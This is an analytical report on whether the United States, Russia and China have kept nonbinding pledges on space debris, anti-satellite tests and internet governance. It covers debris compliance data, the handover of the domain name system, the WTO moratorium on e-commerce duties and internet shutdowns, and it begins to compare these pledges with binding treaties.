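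Constellation operators now mostly use low orbits, so almost 90 percent of their satellites would meet the 25-year limit without being lowered. Operators still tend to lower them at the end of a mission. Most of the satellites of 100 to 1,000 kilograms in the table belong to constellations, which explains why 51 percent came down early.

Ordinary satellites have improved much less. In its debris forecasts, ESA assumes that 15 percent of disposals succeed for satellites outside constellations, based on satellites whose missions ended in 2017 or later. For constellations, it generally assumes 90 percent when operators have not published better information, but that figure is the minimum in the guidelines, not a rate ESA measured.

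Much of the rise in average compliance reflects a change in who launches satellites and where they put them, so it does not show that the typical operator has become more careful. The guidelines may have influenced those choices, but the commercial advantages of low orbits would probably have led companies there anyway.

### Geostationary satellites

Geostationary satellites are a better test because none of them can comply by accident. An operator has to save enough fuel to raise the satellite a few hundred kilometers, and must stop earning money from it while its engines still work.

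Most operators move their satellites out of the protected zone when their missions end. In each of the last ten years, operators tried to do this with 85 to 100 percent of the satellites that reached the end of their missions, and in most years 70 to 90 percent of those satellites climbed far enough to meet the guideline. The success rate has risen over time and is now leveling off, though it was low in 2015 and 2022.

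Operators themselves benefit from moving dead satellites out of the way. Positions above busy regions are scarce and valuable, and a company that leaves a dead satellite near its own position endangers its next one. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the guidelines from self-interest. At the least, the guidelines gave operators a common standard for how far to raise a retiring satellite, and Downs and colleagues would expect an unenforced norm to work for this kind of coordination problem.

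### Rocket stages

A rocket's last stage usually reaches orbit with the satellite it carries. It can weigh several tons and has no use after releasing the satellite. The safest way to dispose of it is a controlled re-entry, in which the operator relights the engine and aims the stage at an empty stretch of ocean.

Controlled re-entries of rocket stages rose from about 10 percent to over 65 percent in a decade, according to ESA. Including stages that will fall on their own, between 60 and 90 percent of the mass of stages that ended their missions in each year of that decade meets the 25-year limit. The rise in controlled re-entries is a bigger change in behavior than most satellite operators have made, because a controlled re-entry uses fuel that could have lifted more cargo. But ESA links part of the rise to constellations, since the companies that launch them fly the same rockets often and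 can make disposal routine.

Accidental break-ups have not become less frequent. ESA counted an average of 9.8 a year over the last two decades, compared with 9.3 over the whole space age. Launches have multiplied, so the average launch has probably become safer, but the IADC considers the total number of break-ups too high to keep debris under control. ESA's list of rocket designs that have repeatedly broken up includes American, Soviet, European and Chinese models.

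Better compliance has not solved the debris problem. ESA expects debris in low orbit to keep growing even if nobody launches anything again, because the objects already there will collide. Old rocket stages account for 65 percent of the present risk. If current behavior continues, ESA estimates that the long-term risk will be four times the level it regards as a first target for sustainability. In 2023 it therefore cut the time its own spacecraft may stay in low orbit after their missions end from 25 years to 5.

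### Chinese, Soviet and American stages

The best public comparison between countries comes from LeoLabs, an American company that tracks objects with its own radars. It focuses on rocket stages above 650 kilometers, where they can stay for decades or centuries. Breaking Defense's *China dumping more rocket bodies in space, endangering low Earth orbit satellites* reports that, by LeoLabs' count, China left 51 stages there between January 2021 and January 2025, 86 percent of the world total. The United States left four and Russia one.

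China launched roughly 250 rockets into orbit in those four years and left a stage above 650 kilometers on about one launch in five. The United States launched roughly 400 and left a stage that high on about one in a hundred. Russia left only one stage, which is a good result, but it launched fewer than 100 rockets, so its low count partly reflects a smaller space program.

The mass of Chinese stages at these heights rose from 98 to 305 tons over the same period. By July 2026, according to the space journalist Leonard David, LeoLabs counted 110 Chinese stages weighing about 365 tons. The Soviet Union and Russia had accumulated 438 stages weighing about 787 tons over 40 years. Darren McKnight, the LeoLabs analyst behind these figures, thinks China could overtake them in 4 to 16 years. At the 2021 to 2025 pace of about 52 tons a year, it would take about eight years.

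Most of the Soviet stages were launched before the guidelines existed, so they do not breach them, but they still matter more than most new debris. McKnight and his colleagues ranked the 50 most dangerous objects in low orbit and found that 76 percent date from before 2000, according to the RNT Foundation's *Remove 50 objects from orbit, cut space junk danger 50%* (2025). But he also counted 26 more stages that operators worldwide had left since January 2024 in orbits lasting over 25 years. Operators now abandon a greater mass of stages each year than they did more than 20 years ago, before the guidelines, according to de Selding's *US-China relations may be the biggest near-term threat*.

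China's new internet constellations are a large part of the reason it leaves rocket stages in orbit. One of them, Qianfan, operates between 800 and 1,160 kilometers and is planned to have 15,000 satellites. Some other countries' rockets release such satellites at lower altitudes, where the stage falls quickly, and the satellites climb the rest of the way with their own engines. Disposing of the stages would use extra fuel or reduce the cargo at a time when China is trying to catch up with Starlink. Lack of skill cannot be the explanation, since China has landed robots on the Moon and Mars.

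Three Chinese rocket stages also exploded within about four years, two from the Long March 6A and one from the privately developed Zhuque-2. Passivation is meant to prevent such accidents, but an explosion does not prove that the operator skipped it, since the equipment can fail.

American companies have abandoned 41 rocket stages in orbit in the last three years, Ewan Wright of the University of British Columbia told ProPublica, and 33 are still there. The figure is ten times the LeoLabs count for the United States mainly because it includes lower and more elongated orbits. Many of those stages may fall within 25 years, so leaving them there may be careless but within the rule. SpaceX says it left 13 of its 134 Falcon 9 upper stages in orbit in 2024 and 3 of 165 in 2025.

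Old American debris can be dangerous too. On 29 March 2026 a dead Globalstar satellite narrowly missed a fragment of an American Delta rocket that launched in 1973 and exploded because of leftover fuel.

### Writing the guidelines into law

Several governments have turned the guidelines into binding rules, and the United States has done so unevenly. In 2022 its Federal Communications Commission, which licenses private satellites, adopted a five-year limit on how long dead satellites may stay in low orbits. The limit applies to new satellites from American companies and from foreign companies that want to serve American customers. In 2023 the commission fined the television company Dish $150,000 for raising an old geostationary satellite only about 120 kilometers instead of the promised 300. No international body could have imposed that fine under the guidelines.

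American companies' rockets face no such limit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses private launches, already requires companies to remove stored energy from spent stages. In September 2023 it proposed requiring them to also clear their stages from busy orbits within 25 years. Companies would have had to file a disposal plan before each launch and choose one of five methods, such as a controlled re-entry or a move to a graveyard orbit. The FAA (2023) said the rule would bring private launches into line with the government's own, and that many already complied.

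Companies objected anyway. SpaceX wrote that the proposal "grossly underestimates the costs" and exaggerated the benefits. The FAA withdrew it on 15 January 2026 in *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2026) to study its legal authority and the industry's costs, but left open the possibility of a new rule. Of the 40 comments the agency had received, 7 raised doubts about its authority and 6 concerned costs.

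SpaceX's behavior suggests that compliance can rise without a binding rule. The company cut the share of stages it left in orbit from about 10 percent to 2 percent while opposing a regulation that would have required something similar. But a company can end a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive, and its competitors do not have to copy it.

China told a UN space committee that it follows the 25-year rule because its national law requires it to. That is hard to reconcile with the rocket stages it has left above 650 kilometers. Either the law has exceptions that China did not mention, or the authorities do not enforce it against Chinese launch companies, most of which are state-owned.

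### Destroying satellites on purpose

Four countries have destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile launched from the ground or sea since the agencies adopted their guidelines. These direct-ascent tests, in which the weapon flies straight up at its target without entering orbit, created much of the trackable debris.

| Test | Height | Trackable fragments | What the government said |
|---|---|---|---|
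| China, January 2007 | 865 km | about 3,530 | It threatened no country |
| United States, February 2008 | about 250 km | about 175 | The satellite carried toxic fuel |
| India, March 2019 | about 300 km | over 50 after four months | The fragments would soon fall |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | over 1,800 | The fragments posed no threat |

China's test did the most lasting damage. It hit an old weather satellite, Fengyun-1C, so high up that the fragments will stay in orbit for decades, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). More than 2,500 were still there 18 years later. No country had destroyed a satellite with a missile in the two decades before the test. China took almost two weeks to confirm it, then said it was not directed at anyone. The test clearly breached the agencies' 2002 guidelines, which China's space agency had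 accepted. The UN version was still within months of being finished.

The United States destroyed a failed spy satellite that was about to fall to Earth with about 450 kilograms of toxic hydrazine fuel on board. The Bush administration said the fuel could hurt people on the ground. Many experts doubted that the danger justified the shot, and Russia and China suspected a weapons test, especially because the navy used a modified missile defense interceptor. But the satellite was in a very low orbit, so its fragments fell to Earth within about two years. The United States therefore has a good case that it followed the guidelines, even if its motive was military.

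India openly said that its test was meant to demonstrate a weapon. It stressed that it had chosen a low target so that the fragments would fall within weeks, but The Verge's *More than 50 pieces of debris remain in space* found dozens still in orbit four months later. The impact also threw some fragments higher than the International Space Station. All the known pieces have since come down. India followed the guideline's advice on height fairly closely, though it is hard to see why the test was "necessary".

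Russia's test is a worse case. It destroyed a dead Soviet satellite, Cosmos 1408, a little above the space station's orbit. The station's crew, including two Russians, had to shelter from the debris in their capsules, so Russia's claim that it posed no threat was wrong. U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021) reported over 1,500 trackable pieces on the day of the test. Samson's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that the count later passed 1,800 and that some pieces were still in orbit in 2026.

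The better reading is that Russia breached the guideline, because it did not have to hit a satellite so near a crewed station. It could have aimed at a lower one or at an empty point in space. Russia could argue otherwise, since the UN text does not define "long-lived" or "sufficiently low", and most of the Russian fragments fell within a few years, far sooner than the 25 years that the agencies tolerate for a dead satellite.

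China seems to have learned to test anti-satellite weapons without leaving long-lived debris. The Secure World Foundation lists over a dozen suspected Chinese tests since 2005, and only the one in 2007 left long-lived fragments. In later tests, China fired at ballistic missiles, which do not stay in orbit, or at no target. The change came after the UN adopted its guidelines, but also after worldwide criticism and a successful hit. Having shown that its weapon worked, China had less reason to repeat the demonstration.

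### The American moratorium and the UN vote

On 18 April 2022 the United States pledged "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". It was the first country to do so, and several others followed. The pledge is more precise than the UN guideline because it makes no exception for low altitudes or tests deemed necessary.

The United States gave up little by making the pledge. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) said the pledge confirmed what had been implicit American policy since 2008. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a Washington think tank, noted that the wording still allows tests against simulated targets. The United States can also keep testing missile defense interceptors against missiles. Those interceptors can hit satellites too, which are usually easier targets because their paths are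 predictable.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that a country with working interceptors gains little from a destructive test. Rivals already know what its interceptors can do, and the fragments endanger its own satellites as well as theirs. It also cannot deny responsibility, because other countries can see who launched the missile. These are good reasons to expect restraint without a pledge, at least from countries like these.

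In December 2022 the United States took its proposal to the UN, where the General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) called on all states to make the same commitment. The resolution passed by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Of the four countries that had carried out such tests, only the United States voted for it. China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. Critics say the resolution is too narrow because it does not cover developing or using these weapons, or weapons based in space. Since 2008 China and Russia have proposed a treaty against weapons in space, which the United States rejects partly because compliance could not be verified.

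Russia and China have not broken the moratorium, because they never accepted it. The only relevant norm that all three great powers have accepted is the weaker one in the debris guidelines.

No country has carried out a destructive anti-satellite test since November 2021. ESA attributes about 2 percent of the break-ups of the past ten years to deliberate destruction, or two events, which matches the Indian and Russian tests. But five years without a test are weak evidence that the moratorium works, because eleven years passed between the American and Indian tests without any such pledge, and Russia and China have not tested since 2021 even though neither has made one.

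Countries have also found other ways to attack satellites. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) finds that 13 countries are developing weapons or other means of interfering with satellites, but that armies at war have used only nondestructive methods, such as jamming. It also notes reports that China may have a new interceptor.

Golden Dome, the missile defense system that Donald Trump announced in 2025, may put the next strain on the American pledge. It is supposed to include interceptors in orbit, and SIPRI warns that other countries could see these as anti-satellite weapons. If one of them destroyed a satellite in a test, the United States would not break its pledge, which covers only missiles launched from Earth. The test would still go against the debris guidelines unless the fragments fell out of orbit quickly.

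### Armed forces and companies under the same guidelines

The guidelines apply equally to television satellites and missile tests, but armed forces have created far more debris per decision than civilian operators. China's 2007 anti-satellite test created more trackable fragments than the accidental 2009 collision of an American communications satellite with a dead Russian one, which produced about 2,300. According to the FAA, the International Space Station maneuvered to avoid debris six times in its first eight years and about twice a year after these two events. By April 2026, anti-satellite tests by the four countries that have conducted them, including Cold War tests, had produced 6,904 cataloged fragments, of which 2,773 were still in orbit. About nine in ten of those still in orbit come from the Chinese test.

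A regulator can refuse a company a licence or, as in Dish's case, fine it, whereas no civilian agency in any of the three countries licenses its armed forces' missile tests. The contrast therefore does not mean that companies are more virtuous. Space agencies also wrote the first guidelines. NASA and its Russian and Chinese counterparts can promise to dispose of their own rockets, but they do not control what their countries' armed forces shoot at.

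The division between military and civilian conduct does not explain everything either. The rocket stages that China leaves in high orbits mostly launch civilian or commercial satellites, and the organizations responsible are largely state companies that the government could instruct to bring the stages down. Those companies will share the consequences of leaving them there. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* notes that in late 2025 debris damaged the window of a Chinese crew's spacecraft at China's space station, and China had to send up an uncrewed replacement.

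## Have governments kept their pledges about the internet?

Private companies run most of the internet, but governments control what those companies may do on their territory. Since 1998 governments have made several nonbinding pledges about how they will use that power. The United States kept the most contested one when it gave up its oversight of the domain name system in 2016. Russia has broken another by cutting off mobile internet across much of the country in 2025 and 2026. Most of the other pledges are harder to classify as kept or broken.

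A state breaches a pledge when it accepts the text and then does something the text rules out. It reinterprets a pledge when it keeps the wording but reads it as permitting what the state wants to do. A state can also withdraw from a pledge, or it may never have joined. One of these pledges expired on its set end date.

| Pledge | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared roles in running the internet (2005) | Mostly kept, with reservations since 2025 | Reinterpreted | Reinterpreted |
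| Handover of the domain name system (2014) | Kept | Not a party | Not a party |
| No customs duties on electronic transmissions (1998) | Kept until it expired in 2026 | Kept until it expired in 2026 | Kept until it expired in 2026 |
| No deliberate shutdowns (2016) | No clear breach | Breached | Breached through blocking |
| Freedom Online Coalition (2011) and Declaration for the Future of the Internet (2022) | Left the Coalition in 2026 | Never joined | Never joined |

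### The Tunis Agenda and its two readings

In 2005 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, coordinated the domain name system under a contract with the US Commerce Department. The system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. China, Russia and many developing countries wanted a body of governments to take over, but the United States refused. That November, the UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) settled on a compromise, the *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society*, which all three great powers accepted.

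Paragraph 34 of the Tunis Agenda defines internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles". Other paragraphs support both sides of the dispute over how much control states should have. Paragraph 35 calls authority over public policy on the internet "the sovereign right of States", and paragraph 68 says all governments should have an equal role. But paragraph 55 says the existing arrangements, in which companies lead day-to-day operations, have worked well, and paragraph 37 recommends involving every group "as far as possible".

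American governments have read the Tunis Agenda as support for leaving ICANN and the engineers in charge. Russia and China start from paragraph 35 and read the Agenda to mean that the state decides and companies carry out its decisions. Since 2019, for example, Russian law has required network operators to install equipment that lets the state regulator filter or reroute traffic. The Agenda's phrase "in their respective roles" is loose enough to allow this, so Russia and China have reinterpreted the Agenda on who governs without clearly breaching it.

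In paragraph 42 of the Agenda, governments reaffirmed the freedom to seek, receive and share information, and agreed that security measures must respect it. China blocks many foreign news sites and social networks, and Russia has done the same on a large scale since 2022. The phrase "respective roles" does not permit this censorship under any reading. China was already censoring the internet when it accepted the Agenda, which had no visible effect on the practice.

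Western governments benefited from another unkept promise. Paragraph 71 of the Tunis Agenda called for a process of "enhanced cooperation" to start by the end of March 2006, so that governments could work out internet policy on an equal footing. Two UN working groups later failed to agree on what the phrase meant. Without that process, the arrangement the United States preferred stayed in place.

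The Agenda's main success is that no intergovernmental body has taken over the technical running of the internet. In 2012 Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments that power in a telecommunications treaty, but they withdrew the proposal after strong opposition. This is weak evidence that the Agenda influenced governments, because keeping the existing system required no action from them.

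### The review of December 2025

The UN General Assembly reviewed the Agenda in 2015 and again in 2025. On 17 December 2025 it adopted the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* without a vote. The document repeats the 2005 definition of internet governance and adds that this governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". It also makes permanent the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting that the Tunis summit created for discussion, with no power to oversee anyone. The UN Secretariat estimated that the changes to the Forum would cost about $1.4 million.

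According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), governments then stated their objections. The United States had "serious reservations" about any standard that "legitimizes international governance of the Internet", dissociated itself from all language contrary to its positions, and objected to references to the UN's new scientific panel on AI. But it did not call for a vote, and it reaffirmed its support for the multi-stakeholder model, so it kept to the part of the Tunis agreement it had always favored.

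Russia distanced itself from three paragraphs, on independent media, information integrity and the role of the UN human rights office, and said it would not consider itself bound by them. The document was not legally binding on any state, but Russia evidently thought that accepting a paragraph without comment would have some drawback.

In a joint statement, China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that negotiators had weakened a plan for governments to talk among themselves in a segment of the Forum. The final text calls for the Forum to arrange a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". India joined the consensus but insisted on the primary role of states. Iran said that enhanced cooperation remained "undefined and unimplemented", which is a fair complaint after twenty years.

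### The American handover of the domain name system

In March 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, announced that it would stop supervising ICANN and approving changes to the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .uk. The announcement was not a treaty or an agreement with another country, so the United States could have dropped the plan without breaking a promise to any particular government.

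American officials had made a similar promise before. In 1998 the Commerce Department committed to letting the private sector take over, with a target date of 2000, but then kept the contract going for another fourteen years. By 2014 keeping it had become politically harder. Snowden's disclosures had strengthened the governments that wanted the UN in charge, and in October 2013 the heads of ICANN and other technical bodies had called for faster progress.

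NTIA required any replacement to support the multi-stakeholder model, keep the system secure and stable, meet the needs of its users and keep the internet open. The agency also ruled out any solution led by governments or an intergovernmental organization. The United States was therefore giving up its own control in a way that denied control to Russia and China.

The United States gave up a small but real power. NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, described its role as procedural, but in 2005 the department pressed ICANN to delay a proposed domain for pornography after conservative groups campaigned against it.

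For two budget years, Congress barred NTIA from spending money on the handover, which forced the agency to extend its contract with ICANN to 30 September 2016. Five weeks before an election, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to add a new ban to a bill needed to keep the government open. According to The Texas Tribune (2016), Cruz argued that the handover would radically change freedom of speech online. The bill passed without the ban, with the support of 72 senators.

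The attorneys general of Texas, Arizona, Oklahoma and Nevada sued on 28 September 2016 to stop the transfer of internet oversight. The Hill's *Judge rejects attempt to stop internet oversight transfer* reports that they raised constitutional objections and warned that the government might lose control of the .gov and .mil domains. Donald Trump, then the Republican nominee, also opposed the transfer. NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016) reports that a federal court in Galveston denied the states' request and that the IANA functions contract expired on 1 October.

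Once the funding ban lapsed, the administration could keep its promise by doing nothing, while opponents needed a new law or a court order to stop it. The remaining steps were private contracts. Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone file, had done this work under an agreement with the US government. NTIA reported that by 24 October 2016 Verisign was doing it under a contract with ICANN instead.

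The Trump administration asked the public in 2018 whether to "unwind" the transition, then left it in place. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru domain. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. If the old contract had still been in force, Washington would have faced strong pressure to intervene. ICANN remains a California corporation subject to American courts and sanctions law, so Russia and China still regard the system as partly American.

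### Customs duties on downloads

In May 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions", which include downloaded software and streamed films. The United States was a member from the start, and China and Russia took on the commitment when they joined, in 2001 and 2012. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), a report from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, explains that a member could not bring a WTO case or retaliate over a breach.

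In 1998, World Trade Organization members promised only to continue their practice of not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions, so the pledge as worded called for no change in their behavior. They kept it fully, as Jose found that no member ever charged such duties.

The moratorium also lapsed twice, from 1999 to 2001 and from 2003 to 2004, because ministerial conferences collapsed over other subjects. No member started charging duties during either gap, so the moratorium was probably not what held them back. Customs officers cannot easily see or value a download, and Jose thinks such practical difficulties mattered more.

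Indonesia came closest to breaking the pledge when it created a tariff category for software and other digital goods. It argued that the moratorium protects only the transmission itself, not the value of its content. The members had never defined "electronic transmissions", so nobody could refute this reinterpretation. In 2025 Donald Trump twice threatened a 100 percent tariff on foreign films, which would also have tested the pledge if it had covered films delivered online.

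As trade moved online, the pledge required governments to forgo taxes on a growing share of commerce. Support for it weakened over the same period. In 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and others threatened to block renewal, and members agreed to extend the moratorium only with an expiry date. In 2024 they agreed that it would end on 31 March 2026, or at the next ministerial conference if that came first.

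That conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States wanted an extension to the end of 2030, while Brazil wanted the usual two years. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking a deal that 164 members had accepted. In Jose's less one-sided account, the Americans had given up their demand for a permanent moratorium, India and South Africa had stopped insisting on expiry, and the sides disagreed about what the compromise should be. In May, Turkey said it would no longer block a temporary extension.

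The WTO moratorium on e-commerce duties ended under its own terms, so no state breached it. The great powers have since rebuilt it in separate groups. Twenty-three members promised not to charge one another these duties, and Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026) names the United States, Britain, Japan and Mexico among them. Digital Policy Alert's *Argentina* (2026) does not list China or Russia as signatories.

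China instead backs a wider Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which permanently bans such duties. In March, 67 members decided to start applying it among themselves. Xinhua's *China welcomes WTO interim arrangements on e-commerce agreement* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce minister's support for putting it into effect on time. Kanth's *MC14* (2026) reports that the first Trump administration pushed for these talks in 2017, but the second did not join the agreement.

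The two camps also disagree about procedure. At a WTO meeting in October 2026, the United States criticized the director-general for agreeing to be the official custodian of the agreement, which the membership as a whole had not recognized. The European Union defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The meeting ended with no decision on the lapsed moratorium.

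### What governments promised about shutdowns

In July 2016 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, condemned measures that intentionally prevent or disrupt access to information online "in violation of international human rights law" and called on all states to stop them. The United States was among the resolution's sponsors. Russia and China tried to weaken the text with amendments that would, among other things, have removed a call for a human rights-based approach to internet access. The Council rejected the amendments and adopted the resolution without a vote, so both countries formally joined the consensus.

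The condition about human rights law limits the pledge much as the similar clause limits the UN cyber norms. Under the main human rights treaty, a government may restrict expression to protect national security, but only by law and no more than necessary.

In 2021 the UN Human Rights Council explicitly condemned internet shutdowns by a vote of 43 to 0, with Russia, China, Cameroon and Eritrea abstaining.

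The resolutions have not visibly reduced shutdowns. Access Now, an advocacy group that keeps the best-known count, recorded 75 shutdowns in 2016 and 296 in 2024, the latter across 54 countries. Some of the rise reflects better detection, but the increase is too large to be an accident of counting. The count is a poor measure of severity, because a blocked messaging app in one district and a national blackout each count as one case. In 2024 Myanmar had 85 shutdowns, India 84, Pakistan 21 and Russia 19. India and Pakistan had both voted for the 2021 resolution.

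### Russia's mobile internet cuts

Russia began cutting mobile internet on a much larger scale in May 2025, around its Victory Day parade. Na Svyazi, a Russian monitoring project, counted more than 2,000 local cuts that July. Its method differs from Access Now's, so the two figures are not comparable. The cuts continued in 2026.

Russian officials said they cut mobile internet because Ukrainian drones use mobile networks to navigate. This explanation has some merit, since in June 2025 Ukraine hit Russian bomber bases with drones controlled over Russian mobile networks. A cut of a few hours in a region under attack could well be lawful, in which case the 2016 resolution would not cover it.

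Some of Russia's internet cuts affected regions thousands of kilometers from Ukraine. In November 2025 the authorities in Ulyanovsk, on the Volga, said restrictions there would last until the end of the war. The government also drew up a list of approved services that keep working during a cut, including state portals, Russian social networks and Max, a messaging app the government promotes. In August it had restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, the main foreign-run rivals to Max. Such a list can serve air defense, but it also steers people toward services the state can monitor. Open-ended cuts over whole regions are very hard to defend as no more than necessary, so Russia has breached the 2016 resolution.

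The UN review of December 2025 took place during these cuts. In paragraph 76, governments stressed the importance of "refraining from Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access", without the condition about unlawful measures. Russia disowned the next two paragraphs but not this one. It can argue that stressing the importance of something is not promising it, but it had an obvious chance to object to the paragraph and did not.

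Iran did object, telling the Assembly that it was not committed to any part of the document that contradicts its laws and values, and naming paragraph 76. Three weeks later, during mass protests, it cut almost the whole country off from the internet. Iran violated its people's rights on a larger scale than Russia did, but it had openly refused the December pledge.

China has seldom needed to shut down the internet in recent years. It did so in Xinjiang for about ten months after the 2009 riots, well before any of these resolutions, but since then it has relied mainly on permanent filtering. The 2016 text also covers measures that block access to particular information, and China's blanket blocking of foreign platforms goes well beyond what a security exception would allow. This breaches the pledge, though China never showed any intention of carrying it out.

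The United States has ordered no comparable blackout. Its most disputed measure is a 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law on national security grounds, and TikTok was unavailable in the country for about half a day in January 2025 before Trump promised not to enforce it. The law left users free to post the same videos elsewhere, so it would be a stretch to call it a shutdown, though a government that blocks American apps could make the same argument about ownership and security.

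### The pledges Russia and China never made

In 2011 the United States and fourteen other governments founded the Freedom Online Coalition in The Hague to defend human rights on the internet and coordinate their diplomacy. It later grew to about forty members. In April 2022 the United States, the European Union and dozens of other countries launched the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, promising not to shut down the internet or block lawful content. Russia and China joined neither, so their censorship doesn't break these pledges, though it does break other commitments they have made.

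The United States has partly withdrawn from its pledges about the internet. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the country to leave 66 international organizations, including the Freedom Online Coalition. Three weeks earlier, American diplomats had told the General Assembly that they strongly supported a multi-stakeholder internet. The order did not mention the Declaration, which has no organization to leave, so the American endorsement formally stands.

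American policy had already moved away from both pledges. In January 2025 an American court struck down federal rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. The Declaration supports the principle behind those rules, but only "subject to applicable law". In March the administration canceled the funding of the Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit that pays for tools to get around censorship, and reversed part of the decision after the fund sued. The cancellation was a retreat from the purpose of both pledges, but neither requires governments to pay for such tools.

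The administration has also changed what it means by internet freedom, and now treats European regulation of social media as a leading threat to it. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American companies to censor. European governments reply that their rules enforce laws against illegal content. Both sides endorsed the Declaration in 2022, and each can cite it in support, since it promises free expression as well as action against illegal and harmful content.

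Membership has not guaranteed good conduct among smaller states either. Kenya belongs to the Coalition and endorsed the Declaration, yet it blocked Telegram during school examinations in 2023 and again in 2024 to stop students from sharing the papers. Blocking a messaging service nationwide is the sort of measure Kenya had promised to avoid, but the Coalition did not expel it.

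## Do binding treaties hold great powers any better?

The norms described so far had no legal force, which might explain why great powers kept them so unevenly. But binding treaties have done only slightly better. Most treaties outside trade and finance have had no measurable effect, and the United States and Russia have abandoned binding nuclear agreements as well as nonbinding ones. When great powers kept a commitment, either the other side could usually see what they were doing and respond in kind, or the great powers had little use for what they had given up.

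### Ambitious targets in nonbinding form

The best-known argument for nonbinding agreements comes from environmental policy. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) collects fourteen case studies on subjects from whaling to nuclear waste dumping, and examines the commitments' effects as well as compliance with them.

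*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) compares binding and nonbinding agreements on pollution. Countries around the North Sea made both kinds. The nonbinding ones were far more ambitious, with clear percentage cuts for major pollutants, and ministers regularly reviewed progress. Governments later wrote some of these targets into binding agreements. Similarly, a 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to acid rain, required its members only to freeze their emissions. A group of them made a separate, nonbinding pledge to cut emissions by 30 percent, and probably cut more than they would have without it.

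Raustiala argues that governments care about complying with treaties, so they avoid promising anything they might fail to deliver. Suppose a government thinks its policies will cut a pollutant by between 10 and 30 percent. It can safely accept a binding target of 10 percent, but in a nonbinding agreement it can aim for 30. Nonbinding targets are therefore most useful when governments do not yet know what they can achieve.

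Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, also found that ambitious norms are easier to reach in nonbinding form. They attribute this less to fear of compliance costs than to flexibility, because a nonbinding text makes it easier to choose who takes part and which sectors it covers. On this account, the 30 percent pledge was ambitious partly because reluctant countries stayed out, which makes it a poor model for agreements that need a particular great power to join.

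Another weakness of the environmental cases is that their conclusions depend on judgments about what would have happened without the pledge. Some pledges were also less demanding than they looked. The costly North Sea rules on nutrient pollution applied only to waters that a government declared sensitive. Norway declared its whole coast sensitive, while Britain declared none of its own North Sea coast, according to *Compliance with Environmental Treaties* (1997), a commentary from the same project. Russia met many of its environmental commitments, such as the Kyoto Protocol, because its economy collapsed, but did badly on those that cost money, such as monitoring radioactive waste dumped at sea.

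Raustiala suspects that nonbinding agreements work best among liberal democracies, which are used to outside scrutiny. Victor, one of the project's editors, also warned in *Enforcing International Law* (2000) that the apparent success of weak enforcement in environmental agreements is misleading and does not carry over to global warming. Both points are reasons not to expect results like the North Sea's from Russia and China on a security matter.

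### What governments trade for legal force

Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) distinguishes whether an agreement is binding, how deep its obligations are, and how compliance is monitored. Governments can trade these off against one another, so a negotiator who insists on a binding text may have to accept weaker obligations or weaker monitoring. Raustiala adds that powerful states can usually shape commitments to their liking, so they tend to accept shallower obligations than weaker states do.

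Putin turned down George W. Bush's offer of a nonbinding deal and obtained a binding one, the 2002 Moscow Treaty. But the treaty wrote down cuts in nuclear weapons that both presidents had already announced, and it had no inspections of its own. Its limit of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads took effect on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

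The broadest test of whether treaties work appeared in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by lead researchers Poirier and Hoffman, summarizes it. The team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases, according to Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects numerically. Only about 82 of them, covering 53 treaties, reported their results in enough detail to combine, as one of the researchers explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*.

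The studies measured different outcomes, such as trade volumes and child labor, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. They then averaged the results by subject and tested which treaty features were associated with larger effects.

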